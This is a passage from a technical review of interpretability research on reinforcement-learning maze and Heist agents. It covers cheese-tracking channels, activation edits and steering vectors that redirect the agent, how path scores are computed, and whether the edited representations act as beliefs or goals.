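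At this depth, the network encodes which way to go, and the position of the activation no longer indicates where the cheese is. The code is tied to the cheese only in mazes like those in training. In large mazes with the cheese outside its training region, the mouse still went up in 95% of the cases where channel 121 was high, but the cheese usually wasn't in that direction. Over 1,000 mazes, modifying the channel raised the share in which the mouse found cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40% to 52%. These results are consistent with the layers between channels 55 and 121 turning a map of the cheese into a direction, with the mouse's tendency to head for the corner mixed in by the end. The project did not trace the path between the two channels.

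Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined the layers leading to channel 55. In the first layer, they saw no single channel that responded specifically to the cheese. But when they clustered positions by their activations across all 64 channels, they could identify positions belonging to the cheese, the mouse, straight paths and corners. Inspecting channels one at a time by eye tends to miss this kind of code. In a later convolutional layer, still before channel 55, they found channels that peaked near the mouse but none that peaked near the cheese. They suggest that the network may need its deeper layers to pick out the goal.

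They also tried the grouping method on the layer that contains channel 55, with little success. One algorithm put nearly all positions into a single class and the rest in classes of their own. This is only weak evidence against the cheese channels, because the cheese strongly affects only a few of the 256 positions in any one maze, which leaves the method little to group.

Neither project repeated the resampling tests, and no one else seems to have repeated them since. The list of eleven channels applies to only one network. Channel numbers are arbitrary, so finding out whether the other 14 maze networks mark the cheese this way would require searching each one separately. The closest comparison is the smaller Heist agent in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*. Its first layer had separate channels for blue keys, red keys and the gem, but in later convolutional layers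 the same channels responded to every kind of object, at different strengths.

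## Redirecting the maze agent by changing one activation

Swapping channels between mazes inserts only activations that the network computed itself. Mini and colleagues also set activations in the cheese channels to values they chose. Changing a single activation in channel 55 was often enough to send the mouse past the cheese to an empty square.

### The edit step by step

Suppose the researcher wants the mouse to go to the board square in row 6, column 17. By the conversion described earlier, that square belongs to the activation in row 4, column 11 of the 16×16 array. Every move then goes like this:

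1. The network processes the current picture as usual, up to the layer that holds the cheese channels.
2. The researcher overwrites the activation at (4, 11) in channel 55 with 5.5. The layer's other 32,767 activations keep their values.
3. The remaining seven convolutions and the dense layers compute action probabilities from the edited layer, and the mouse draws its move from them.

The researcher has to apply the edit at every move because the network has no memory. If they stopped, the next move would come from the unedited network.

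Real cheese produces an activation of about 0.6 in channel 55, so 5.5 is roughly nine times the natural value. Mini and colleagues found that exaggerated values worked better than natural ones, and they chose 5.5 by hand, using a single maze.

Writing the number into channel 88 instead has a similar effect. Mini and colleagues also replaced all of channel 55 with 5.6 at the target and −0.2 at the other 255 positions, which redirected the mouse about as well. The only side effect they noticed was a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement erased the patch that marked it. The exact pattern of negative values in the rest of the channel therefore doesn't seem to matter much.

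Two further variants edit several channels. One writes 2.3 at the target position in each of the seven "effective" channels, and the other writes 1.0 in each of the eleven cheese channels. The team tuned the strength of the eleven-channel edit for its effect too, so comparisons between edits partly depend on how well they tuned each one.

### Scoring a path

To compare the edits, the team needed a number for how strongly the network steers the mouse towards a given square. In these mazes, exactly one direct path joins the starting square s_0 to a target s_t. Let a_i be the move that continues along this path from square s_i, and π(a_i | s_i) the probability that the policy gives to that move. The *normalized path probability* is

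P_path(s_t | π) = [π(a_0 | s_0) × π(a_1 | s_1) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1})]^(1/t)

The product in brackets is the probability that the mouse walks the direct path without a detour or pause. Taking the t-th root gives the geometric mean of the step probabilities, which keeps distant squares from scoring close to zero just because many steps lead to them. A policy that gives every correct step a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8 whether the path has five steps or fifty. If the target is the starting square, the score is the probability of standing still.

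An agent with a seemingly high score can still be unlikely to walk the whole path. If each of ten steps has probability 0.647, the chance of taking all ten is 0.647^10, or about 1.3%. At 0.695 per step it is about 2.6%, so a modest gain in the score roughly doubles the chance.

This is still not a success rate, because a mouse can reach the target without taking the direct path. For example, if the policy in a corridor with no turnings gives probability 0.65 to walking on and 0.35 to standing still, the corridor scores only 0.65, even though the mouse is certain to reach the end given enough time.

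The score can also overstate the network's performance. On a twenty-step path, for example, the policy might assign a probability of 0.99 to the correct move at nineteen steps and 0.05 at the only junction. The score would be 0.85, but the mouse would take the correct turn only one time in twenty.

Averaging over squares also hides differences between paths. If every square on two ten-step paths scores 0.647, the agent has a 1.3% chance of walking each path directly. If the squares on one path score 0.95 and those on the other score 0.344, the average is the same, but the chances are 60% and almost zero. The average score therefore can't show whether an edit works a little everywhere or very well in a few places.

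### Edits against real cheese

Mini and colleagues ran the comparison on 100 mazes. They removed the cheese to reduce variance, then took each open square in turn as the target and scored the path to it. They scored the paths for the unedited network, for each of the three edits, and for the unedited network with real cheese on the target square. Most of the results appear as heatmaps that colour each square by its score as the target, so in a heatmap for an edited network, each open square shows the result of a different edit.

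Some of those edits are identical. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* notes that the maze generator always leaves a square open if its row and column are both even, and always makes it a wall if both are odd. Because the mazes also have no loops, a 13×13 maze has exactly 97 open squares. The maze covers only 8×8 = 64 activations of the array, so some neighbouring squares receive the same edit, and the edit doesn't specify which one is the target.

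In 13×13 mazes, the average score over all open squares was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with the edit to all eleven channels. The seven-channel edit scored between the two on the team's graph of scores by maze size. All of the edits scored higher than the unedited network but lower than real cheese.

Mini and colleagues don't report averages for the unedited network or for real cheese, and 0.647 is hard to interpret without them. The unedited mouse already scores well on any square along its usual path to the top-right corner, so an edit can score well there without changing anything. The heatmaps show that the edits enlarge the high-scoring area and that real cheese enlarges it more, but not whether an edit closes a quarter or three quarters of the gap between the unedited network and real cheese.

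The team takes the better performance of the eleven-channel edit as evidence that the network spreads its goal over many channels. The edit strengths give this some support. The single-channel edit writes 5.5 in total, the seven-channel edit 7 × 2.3 = 16.1 and the eleven-channel edit 11. If only the total mattered, the seven-channel edit should have worked best, but the eleven-channel edit did better with smaller values in more channels. Imperfect tuning of the other two edits could produce the same order, however.

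All of these scores come from mazes without cheese. In a maze with cheese, editing one channel leaves the real cheese marked in the other ten, so the mouse may go to the real cheese instead. In some of the team's examples, the mouse ignores the real cheese and walks to the edited position, but the averages don't measure how often this happens.

### Squares that are hard to reach

The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and the team calls its direct route to the top-right corner the *top-right path*. Squares get harder to target the further they lie from this path. With the seven-channel edit, the average score was about 0.9 on the path, below 0.3 at 25 steps away, and around 0.2 from there out to 50 steps. At a score of 0.3, the mouse has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of walking a 25-step path directly, so the edit effectively fails at those distances.

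Some of this fall would appear without any edit. On the top-right path, the unedited mouse tends to walk on. In a side branch, it tends to turn back, so every further step into the branch multiplies another small probability into the product. Suppose the policy gives 0.9 to each correct step on the path and 0.1 to each correct step in a branch. A target twenty steps from the start then scores as follows:

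| Steps on the top-right path | Steps in the branch | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.17 |

To separate the edit's effect from this, Mini and colleagues divided each square's score with the edit by its score without it. The average ratio was highest, at about 5, for squares near the top-right path. It fell with distance but stayed above 1, so they conclude that the edit raises the probability of reaching a square at any distance.

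That conclusion is right about the average ratio, but it makes the edit sound more effective than it is. If an edit raises the score of a twenty-step path from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio is 2, and the chance of a direct walk grows about a million times. But it only grows from 10^−20 to 10^−14, so the mouse still has almost no chance of walking straight there. A few squares with tiny unedited scores can also raise the average ratio a lot.

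Scores for all three edits also fell as mazes grew. Larger mazes contain more squares far from the top-right path, and only large mazes contain the most distant ones, so the declines with size and distance may have the same cause. The team had earlier got the opposite impression from three randomly generated mazes in its web post, where the larger one seemed easier to control with the eleven-channel edit. The measurements on 100 mazes are much better evidence.

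To test how well its main examples generalized, the team edited the same positions in 15 mazes of the same size, again setting the activation to 5.5. The edit often failed, especially at positions far from the top-right path, and the mouse went to its usual region near the corner instead. In some mazes, the mouse's most probable route didn't change at all.

In reply to a commenter, a team member guessed that changing around eleven activations could send the mouse to the top left corner of the largest mazes about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. Nobody had measured these rates.

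### Why a number written by hand can work

At the layer with the cheese channels, some channels carry information about the cheese and others carry information about the walls and the mouse. During training, the later layers learned to combine the two into a move that brings the mouse closer to the cheese. The edit changes only the cheese information, so the later layers receive roughly the numbers they would get from a board with the cheese on the target square. The network can then find its way to the new square without further training, and the mouse doesn't try to walk through walls because the channels that describe them are intact.

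On this account, the edit substitutes for an observation. The researcher replaces the activations of the cheese channels, f(c) in the notation of the swapping experiments, with a rough imitation of f(c′). Adding cheese to the image itself, where possible, would work better than the edit.

The hand edit imitates real cheese very roughly, producing one enormous activation in one channel instead of a patch of moderate activations in eleven. The enormous value may partly make up for the missing values in the other channels. As a simplified example, suppose a filter in the next layers gives equal weight to all eleven channels, and each peaks at 0.6 on real cheese. The filter then receives 11 × 0.6 = 6.6. With no cheese in the maze, writing 0.6 into channel 55 alone would give the filter only 0.6, but writing 5.5 gives it most of the normal amount. The real channels don't count equally, and a real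 patch covers more than one activation, so the close match in this example is a coincidence.

After the edit, the mouse usually walks the corridors as competently as before, whether or not it goes to the target. This was not obvious in advance. Mini and colleagues point out that the network might have used the cheese channels to work out where the top-right corner was, in which case two channels that marked cheese in different places could have ruined its ability to get around the maze.

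Many of the successes would also fit a cruder explanation, in which the peak only pulls the mouse in a straight line towards itself while the rest of the network keeps it moving along corridors. The mouse's behaviour gives this some support, since the straight-line distance to the cheese helps to predict whether the mouse will go for it, even when the number of steps is known. To test whether the mouse instead uses a learned route-finding computation, one could choose targets whose direct path begins by leading away from them. A mouse that was only pulled towards the peak would take the wrong turning there. The published scores average over all targets, so they don't distinguish the two explanations.

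### What the account predicts

If an edit only imitates cheese, it should fail to draw the agent to places where real cheese would also fail. The edit is made halfway through the network, before the layers that weigh the cheese against the corner, so the edited peak must still outweigh the corner, as real cheese must.

The mouse often heads for the top-right corner instead of real cheese when the cheese is far from that corner. In one pair of mazes from Mini and colleagues, the mouse detours four squares for cheese close to the top right but won't detour two for cheese further away. In the student project on the last convolutional layer, the unedited mouse found cheese in the bottom-right corner in 40% of mazes, but these were only 15×15 squares. The author chose that size because the mouse hardly ever found the cheese there in 25×25 mazes. Edits also work best near the route to the top right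 and worse in larger mazes.

The project also offers a reason, based on channel 73 in the last layer, where a high total means "go right". At junctions where this total was high and the cheese lay outside its training region, the mouse went right in 98% of cases. Going right led toward the cheese in 33% of the mazes and toward the corner in 67%. Somewhere between the cheese channels and the last layer, the network often selects the corner even when real cheese is visible, and a peak written into channel 55 passes through the same layers.

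The first prediction broadly holds, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the mouse heads for the top right by default. Any weak influence would fail in the places furthest from that route, whether or not it worked by imitating cheese. A better test would compare the edit with real cheese at each square, which the team could do because it scored every target both ways. If the account is right, edits should fail at the same squares where real cheese fails. If the exaggerated peak drew the mouse to many squares where real cheese doesn't, the later layers would be responding more strongly to the peak than to cheese, and the idea of a substitute observation would need correcting. A value nine times too large still did worse on average than real cheese, which is some evidence for the account.

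The second prediction is that these edits can't give the network a new kind of goal. In training, the cheese was only ever a place to go, so an edit can change only which place that is. For example, an edit probably won't make the mouse avoid a square, since a large negative value at the target would reach the later layers only through the skip connection. It probably won't make the mouse wait at the target either, because every training game ended when the mouse touched the cheese and the network never had to decide what to do afterwards. The path score also doesn't measure whether the mouse stays.

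The maze results don't contradict this prediction, but they hardly test it, because in every success that Mini and colleagues report with a hand-written peak, the agent simply walks to a location. They say they also tried other changes to channel 55, such as multiplying all its activations by −1, and found them interesting, but they left out the results.

### A belief or a goal?

The project's supervisor, Alexander Turner, and his colleagues call their finding a "motivational API". An API lets one program control another, so the phrase suggests that the network has a place where one can set the agent's goal. A commenter on the post on the forum LessWrong asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation. Moving the cheese should change the agent's belief about where the cheese is, and channel 55 changes in just that way.

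There is a strong case for calling the edited activation a belief about where the cheese is. Telling someone that their keys are in the kitchen will send them there only if they are looking for their keys, and it doesn't change what they want. The maze edits seem to work the same way. They change where the cheese appears to be, and the mouse then goes for it or ignores it much as it would if real cheese were there. How strongly the cheese attracts the mouse compared with the corner depends on something else in the network, which the edit doesn't change.

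The commenter also thought the distinction mattered in practice. In a clever agent that makes complicated plans, a false belief wouldn't reliably produce a chosen type of behaviour, such as putting all the red balls in the blue basket, so one would want to edit the agent's values instead.

The team gave two answers. The first was the suggestion, mentioned earlier, that each channel encourages the mouse to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. If the channels only recorded a fact, one would expect the later layers to use them interchangeably. The second was that "cheese-seeking motivation" means whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a region of the maze, where that region follows the cheese if there is any. Changing where the agent locates the cheese is therefore one way to change its motivation. Any motivation must consist of simpler operations that don't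 look like wanting when examined separately, so it is not surprising that channel 55 looks like a plain record of a position.

The second answer is reasonable, but it settles the question by definition, so no experiment on this network could count against it. The first answer is an empirical claim, but it rests on the contrast between channels 42 and 55, which is thin evidence. The two sides largely agree on the practical point. The team accepted that editing beliefs wouldn't give control over much more capable agents, and said it was mainly interested in how learned motivations are built.

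It is still unclear whether the network represents the cheese's position separately from its tendency to move toward it. This network is poorly suited to testing that, because cheese was worth 10 points in every training game. The cheese's position was therefore nearly equivalent to where the agent should go, and nothing in training favored representing the two separately.

A new agent could be trained so that they come apart. Suppose the colour of the walls shows whether touching the cheese earns 10 points or costs 10, and the maze has an exit that the mouse can use instead. The researcher finds the channels that respond to cheese, then writes a peak at an empty square. The two readings predict different behaviour in the mazes with bad cheese:

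| If the channel marks | Peak where cheese is good | Peak where cheese is bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| where the cheese is | The mouse goes to it | The mouse avoids it |
| where to go | The mouse goes to it | The mouse goes to it |

The unedited activations would help too. A channel that records the cheese's position should peak on bad cheese as well as good, while one that marks a destination should peak only on good cheese. Both sides might well be right, with earlier layers recording position and later layers marking destinations.

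One test needs no new training. Like the DRC, the maze network outputs a forecast of future reward as well as action probabilities. Real cheese close to the mouse should raise this forecast. If a hand-written peak close to the mouse raises it by a similar amount, the peak affects the reward forecast as well as the mouse's movement, as a belief about the cheese's location should. This result would only be suggestive, because both outputs come from the same dense layer, so a change that affects one will tend to affect the other.

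The Heist agent is closer to the experiment with good and bad cheese, because a key is worth fetching only until the player has it. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that adding the same amount to every activation in a channel can redirect this agent completely. Such an edit favours no position, so it is hard to describe as a false belief about where something is.

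## The pull towards the top-right corner and whole-layer steering vectors

A peak in the cheese channels competes with the mouse's tendency to head for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that mark the cheese but identified none that mark the corner. They studied the pull towards the corner by measuring when the mouse goes there instead of to the cheese, and by editing all of a layer's activations at once.

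### When the mouse goes for the cheese

The team ran the n = 5 network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They then dropped the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, where it had always been in training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes, which is therefore the accuracy of always guessing "cheese".

To beat that guess, the team used logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a weighted sum of features:

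P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + …

A negative weight b means that the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when that feature is large. The team tried eleven features, nearly all of them distances, and settled on three that together predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy:

| Feature | Weight | Accuracy without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
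| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The three features remove a little over a third of the errors the simple guess makes. No predictor could remove all of them, because the mouse picks its moves at random and can end up in different places in the same maze.

Of the three distances, only the step count should matter to an agent trained on discounted reward, because only a longer walk delays the reward. But dropping the distance between the cheese and the corner reduces accuracy the most, which is good evidence that the corner still influences the agent's choice when the cheese is in plain view.

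The evidence about the straight-line distance to the cheese is weaker because, in these mazes, it has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps. This collinearity makes it hard to separate their effects in a regression, which may give all the weight to one feature, or give one too much and the other a weight of the wrong sign to compensate. As a check, the team started with the six features that beat the simple guess on their own, refitted the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, and kept the features whose weights never changed sign. Only the three in the table remained.

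Even so, dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs it did not lower accuracy at all. The paper's table for the six-feature regression gives this distance a positive weight, but that is probably a misprint, since the team's earlier web version of the table has a minus sign.

There is also experimental evidence that the number of steps matters. When the team edited a maze by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the network became far less likely to go for the cheese. Mini and colleagues are confident that the number of steps influences the choice, but only suspect that the straight-line distance does.

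They also fitted the three features to 13 of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained, with n from 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The distance from cheese to corner and the number of steps had negative weights in all 13. The weight on the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in the n = 14 network. Even the n = 15 network, which was trained with cheese placed anywhere in a 15×15 region, was less likely to pursue cheese that was far from the corner.

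The team concludes that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one it follows. The statistics fit that description, but they don't rule out an agent with one fixed set of preferences. If such an agent gained a little from every step near the corner and a lot from touching the cheese, it would also neglect cheese far from the corner. The team considered this kind of model and doubted that it would match the numbers, but did not fit one.

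### Subtracting the cheese

The second approach uses steering vectors. Let A(m, c, p) be the 32,768 activations of the layer with the cheese channels when the maze is m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at p. Let s be the mouse's starting square, and write ∅ when there is no cheese. The *cheese vector* is

v_cheese = A(m, c, s) − A(m, ∅, s)

The team computes v_cheese once per maze. At every later move, it adds α · v_cheese to the layer's activations and then runs the remaining layers. Setting α = −1 subtracts the vector.

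On the starting square, the subtraction gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. Turner, in a follow-up post, points out that this no longer holds once the mouse moves. Let d(p) = A(m, c, p) − A(m, ∅, p) be the effect of the cheese on the layer when the mouse is at p. The vector is d(s), so the edited layer contains

A(m, c, p) − d(s) = A(m, ∅, p) + [d(p) − d(s)]

The term in brackets is the error. Because the layers up to this point are convolutional, an activation can contribute to the error only if the part of the picture it depends on includes the cheese and at least one of the two mouse positions. Everywhere else, the subtraction removes the cheese exactly. The edit should therefore nearly hide the cheese for most of the mouse's route and be least accurate when the mouse is near the cheese.

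The results over 100 mazes fit this. At the decision square, the median probability of the move towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. It rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. Adding random numbers of a similar size didn't have the same effect as the edit, but made the policy partly incoherent. In two mazes that Mini and colleagues plotted, the edited network behaved just as the unedited one did when the cheese was removed. In a third, small differences remained.

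Adding the vector (α = +1) had almost no effect, and subtracting it did not work in every maze. These results did not fit the team's first idea, that the vector carried a general motivation to find cheese. Grietzer therefore proposed that the vector affects only whether the network detects cheese at one particular place.

### Adding the corner

A colleague then argued that if the method worked in general, it should yield more than one vector. Turner had already failed to find a second one, but Grietzer had since noticed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the corridors reach closer to the extreme corner. Turner edited a maze to add a corridor leading up to the extreme corner and recorded the layer's activations in both versions. If m′ is the maze with the added corridor, the *top-right vector* is

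v_corner = A(m′, c, s) − A(m, c, s)

The published definitions conflict. In the main text of their paper, Mini and colleagues subtract the edited maze from the original, which reverses the sign, and they also remove the cheese from the edited maze. In an appendix, they subtract the original from the edited maze, as above. Turner's post says the cheese stays the same in both mazes but doesn't specify the order of subtraction. It lists the edited maze first and describes the procedure as the same as for the cheese vector, where the version without the feature is subtracted.

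The behaviour supports the same conclusion. If an extra corridor strengthens the attraction to the corner, adding the vector should strengthen it only if the edited maze comes first in the subtraction. Leaving the cheese out of only one maze would also have mixed the cheese vector into the result.

Across the 100 mazes, adding the top-right vector raised the probability of the move towards the corner at the decision square. In some mazes, the unedited mouse stopped at a dead end well short of the corner, but it reached the corner when the vector was added. The vector usually had less effect in smaller mazes, and it had none in one 3×3 maze. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner.

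The effect of the vector did not grow steadily with its strength. In one maze, half the vector had a minor effect and the whole vector had a strong one. At ten times the vector, the policy was mostly back to normal except in the right-most column, and at twenty times it favoured moves down and to the left. If the vector only controlled how strongly the policy was drawn to the corner, increasing it should not have reversed the effect. The largest multiples probably push the later layers far outside their training range.

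Mini and colleagues also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, and the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They were surprised that the two edits did not interfere. This may be partly because each vector is non-zero only near the place where its two pictures differ, so when the cheese is far from the corner, the vectors change largely separate activations.

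This combination is a mild test, however, because both edits make the corner more attractive relative to the cheese and so push the mouse the same way at the decision square. A harder test would combine edits that pull in opposite directions, such as the top-right vector and a hand-written peak in channel 55 at the bottom-right corner.

### Why each vector works in only one direction

Turner wrote that he did not know why adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector fails. Two hypotheses seem plausible, and both could be true.

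One explanation is that both vectors change what the network detects in the image. When the cheese is already visible, adding the cheese vector gives the network no new information, while subtracting it hides the cheese. The top-right vector represents a corridor that the original maze lacks. Adding it makes the layer respond as if the corridor were there, while subtracting it removes something already absent. A commenter on Turner's post suggested this reading of the top-right vector, which extends Grietzer's idea about the cheese.

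The algebra supports it on the starting square, where adding v_corner to A(m, c, s) gives exactly A(m′, c, s), the activations of an unedited network looking at the maze with the extra corridor. The mouse's heading for the corner in the maze the vector came from is therefore no more surprising than Grietzer's original observation.

The hypothesis also predicts the effects of the reverse edits. Adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should draw the mouse to the spot where the cheese would be, and subtracting the top-right vector in a maze with the extra corridor should weaken the pull towards the corner. On the starting square of the source maze, both results follow from how the vectors are defined, so the informative tests would use other squares and mazes.

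The other hypothesis concerns the later layers, whose output may be flat on one side of the normal activations. Suppose one later unit computes g(a) = ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 0.6) from a cheese activation a, so that it rises up to 0.6 and then stays there. Another computes h(a) = ReLU(a) from an activation that is 0 when the corridor is absent. Let the cheese vector contain 0.6 at the first activation and the top-right vector 0.5 at the second:

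| Unit | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g, for cheese | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| h, for the corridor | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

This reproduces both asymmetries, but the units are invented, and nobody has shown that the maze network contains anything like them. Another commenter on Turner's post proposed looking for them by adding the vector at strengths that increase in small steps from negative to positive, and recording how the output of the next few layers changes at each step. A flat stretch on one side would support this explanation.

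Any explanation also has to allow for exceptions such as the network trained with n = 6. In that network, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze, although subtracting it had much the same effect as it does for n = 5.

### Using a vector in another maze

The cheese vector from one maze usually does nothing in another, but it does work when the cheese is in the same place on the board, even if the walls are different. The team's plots suggest that it still works when the cheese is up to about two squares away in each direction. A map-aligned code predicts this pattern, because a shift of two squares moves the cheese by 1.28 positions in the 16×16 array, and the vector still overlaps much of the patch it has to cancel. With a larger shift, the subtraction changes activations that weren't marking cheese and leaves the real patch in place.

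The top-right vector is less specific to the maze it was computed in. When Turner computed it in one maze and added it in another, the mouse went to the corner. In a third maze, the mouse didn't quite reach the corner, and the vector seemed to push it up and then right.

Convolution at least partly explains why the vector isn't tied to the walls of the maze it was computed from. The two mazes used to compute it differ only by the corridor, so activations whose part of the picture doesn't include the corridor are identical in both, and the vector is exactly zero there. Adding the vector to another maze's activations therefore leaves most of that maze's wall information intact. The vector also carries over more widely than the cheese vector because the corner is at the same place on the board in every maze of the same size, while the cheese can be anywhere.

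If this account is right, a top-right vector should transfer poorly between mazes of different sizes, and Turner found a case where it did. When he added a top-right vector from a 3×3 maze in a larger one, it attracted the mouse to the middle. A 3×3 maze occupies only the middle nine squares of the 25×25 board, so its top-right corner is almost at the board's centre. The mouse walked competently to roughly where the corner had been in the source maze, which suggests that the top-right vector is tied to a location too.

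The result comes from one pair of mazes, and the plots for the other transfers also show individual examples, so it is unknown how often either vector transfers.

Subtracting a cheese vector also works on other maze networks, though each network needed its own vector. Turner predicted with 80% confidence that the method would visibly work on at least seven of the 14 others. By his reading of the plots, it worked on all except n = 1, where the mouse never goes out of its way for cheese, and n = 2, where it rarely does and the result was ambiguous.

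### Channels for "up" and "right"

The student project studied the pull towards the corner in the last convolutional layer. Its author compared two nearly identical mazes, picked the ten channels that differed most, and labelled each by the direction that seemed to raise its activation. Seven labels named a single direction and together covered all four. The other three named two, such as "down or left". The author tested only two of the labels on random mazes, "up" for channel 121 and "right" for channel 73.

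As described earlier, when channel 121 was high in mazes with cheese outside its training region, the mouse nearly always went up, although the cheese usually wasn't that way. The upward moves are expected if the channel, which lies just before the dense layers, drives moves in that direction. The channel's high activation when the cheese was elsewhere is more informative, because it shows that the pull towards the corner had already outweighed the pull towards the cheese by this point in the network. The competition between them must therefore have happened at least partly in earlier layers. The further the cheese was from the corner, the less likely the channel was to point to it, in line with the regression on distances.

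Setting channel 121 to zero helped the mouse find cheese in the bottom-right corner more often. In 15.7% of the 1,000 mazes, only the edited network found the cheese, and in 3.5% only the unedited one did. This shows that the channel causes upward moves, but not that it belongs to a corner-seeking mechanism, because weakening any tendency to go up should help a mouse whose cheese is at the bottom. Zeroing another channel that promotes upward moves, or testing the same edit on cheese in the top left, would help to tell whether the channel is part of a corner-seeking mechanism or only promotes upward moves.

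Zeroing 16 important channels together changed the policy a lot in one of the two original mazes, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. Other channels evidently also carry information about where to go.

The author hypothesizes that many components each push for a direction, some towards the cheese and others towards the corner, and that the dense layers add up these pushes. The author also guesses that the network first learned to go to the corner, then learned to correct its route for the cheese, and stopped changing once it reached the cheese every time, which left much of the first tendency in place. Recording the network's behaviour throughout training could test this, since the pull to the corner should appear before the pull to the cheese if the guess is right.

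### A place, a direction or a habit

The network might represent the corner as a location in its map, as it does the cheese. Some channel would then have a peak at the corner, and the peak's position would change with the size of the maze. The top-right square of a 13×13 maze is at row 6, column 18 of the board, which corresponds to the activation at (4, 11). In a 25×25 maze, the top-right square corresponds to (0, 15). The mouse that went to the middle of the larger maze fits this idea. If such a channel exists, erasing its peak should let the mouse follow a hand-written peak in channel 55 to the parts of the maze where those edits now fail. Moving the corner peak should move the mouse's default destination.

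Alternatively, the network might favour moves up and to the right wherever the mouse is, without marking a destination. The commenter who proposed the extra-corridor reading sketched such an agent, which gains more the further up and right it gets and receives a bonus for cheese. This would more easily explain the mazes where the mouse stops at a dead end below the corner, and the transfer that sent the mouse up and then right. The channels in the last layer are weaker evidence for a directional pull than they seem, because the network also turns the cheese into a direction there, even though earlier layers represent the cheese's location. An editor could strengthen or weaken such a pull, as zeroing channel 121 does, but could not use it to choose a destination.

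The tendency might also consist of many separate responses to local wall patterns, each of which happened to lead towards the cheese in training. It would then be a habit with no goal stored anywhere, and changing it would mean finding and editing the responses one by one or retraining the network. The top-right vector counts somewhat against the extreme version of this explanation, since adding one pattern in one region of the layer consistently changes the mouse's moves at many squares. But a habit could include a strong response to corridors that open near the top right, and the vector would trigger that too.

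These possibilities can hold at different depths of the same network. An early layer could mark the open corridor nearest the corner, and later layers could turn that mark into moves up and right. The network could also learn some habits alongside this.

A simple search for the place version would average each of the 128 channels over many mazes without cheese, separately for each maze size, and look for a peak that moves from (4, 11) to (0, 15) as the maze grows from 13×13 to 25×25. The maze's outer walls also move with its size and would show up in these averages, so a candidate channel would still need the swapping test that the team used for the cheese.

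## Choosing among several objects in Heist

The maze agent had only one kind of object to fetch. Heist has keys as well as a gem, and the game always generates the keys in the order blue, green, red. The University of Cape Town thesis examined how a network keeps track of which object comes next, and whether an edit could change its choice. Jonathan Shock supervised the thesis, which has not been peer-reviewed by a journal or conference.

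The agent keeps to the trained order even when nothing enforces it. The author built a *cross maze* with no locks and four arms, each containing one of the three keys or the gem. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first in 93% of runs. An edit that sends it to another object must therefore overcome a strong preference.

### The network

The agent is a smaller IMPALA network with five convolutional layers instead of 15. Its design follows the 2020 article *Understanding RL Vision*, whose network, like the maze network, has no memory of earlier pictures. A network without memory has to identify the next object from the current picture alone, using the keys still in the maze, the locks still shut, and the keys shown in the corner of the screen.

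The agent trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of generated levels, because the small network failed to learn the game from the usual fixed sets of 200 to 500. After training, the agent averaged 9.99 out of a possible 10 points per game. The author saved 60 snapshots of the network during training, but most of the results come from one of them.

### One set of channels for four objects

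To see how the network tells the objects apart, the author put the agent at the foot of a T-shaped maze with an object at the end of one arm, and let it walk to the object once. At every step, the author made four versions of the image that differed only in that object, ran the network on each, and averaged each channel's activations over all positions. This gives four curves per channel, one for each object, all for the same walk.

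The author found that in the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, rather than each object having its own channels. The objects' activation curves rose and fell together but at different heights. Their average correlation was 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last convolutional layer.

Correlation measures whether two curves move together and ignores the gap between them. Suppose a channel averages −3, −2 and −4 over three steps with the blue key in place, and −1, 0 and −2 with the gem. The correlation is exactly 1, although the gem's curve is always 2 higher. The author's interpretation is that the later layers identify the target object from the activation level.

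The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The four pictures have the same walls and the same agent, so most of the change from step to step comes from the agent's movement, which is identical in all of them. A channel that ignored the objects would have a correlation of 1. The gaps between the curves are more informative, because they show that the channels respond to all four objects to different degrees. But each T-shaped maze contained only one object, so the experiment can't distinguish a channel that detects a green key from one that encodes the green key as the next goal, and a filter that responds more to one colour than another would also produce gaps.

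The author also used sparse autoencoders to check whether the shared channels contained hidden, separate codes for each object. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. It can sometimes separate concepts that share channels. The author trained five on each of conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as the layer has channels. With the reconstructed activations in place of the originals, the agent performed almost as usual (102% and 99.6% of its normal score). But the features, like the channels, responded to several objects at different levels.

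This is evidence against hidden channels for each object, but its strength depends on how sparse the features were. The autoencoders reproduced nearly all the variation in the activations. If the sparsity penalty was weak, they could have done this by learning near copies of the original channels, and training would have done little to make them separate anything.

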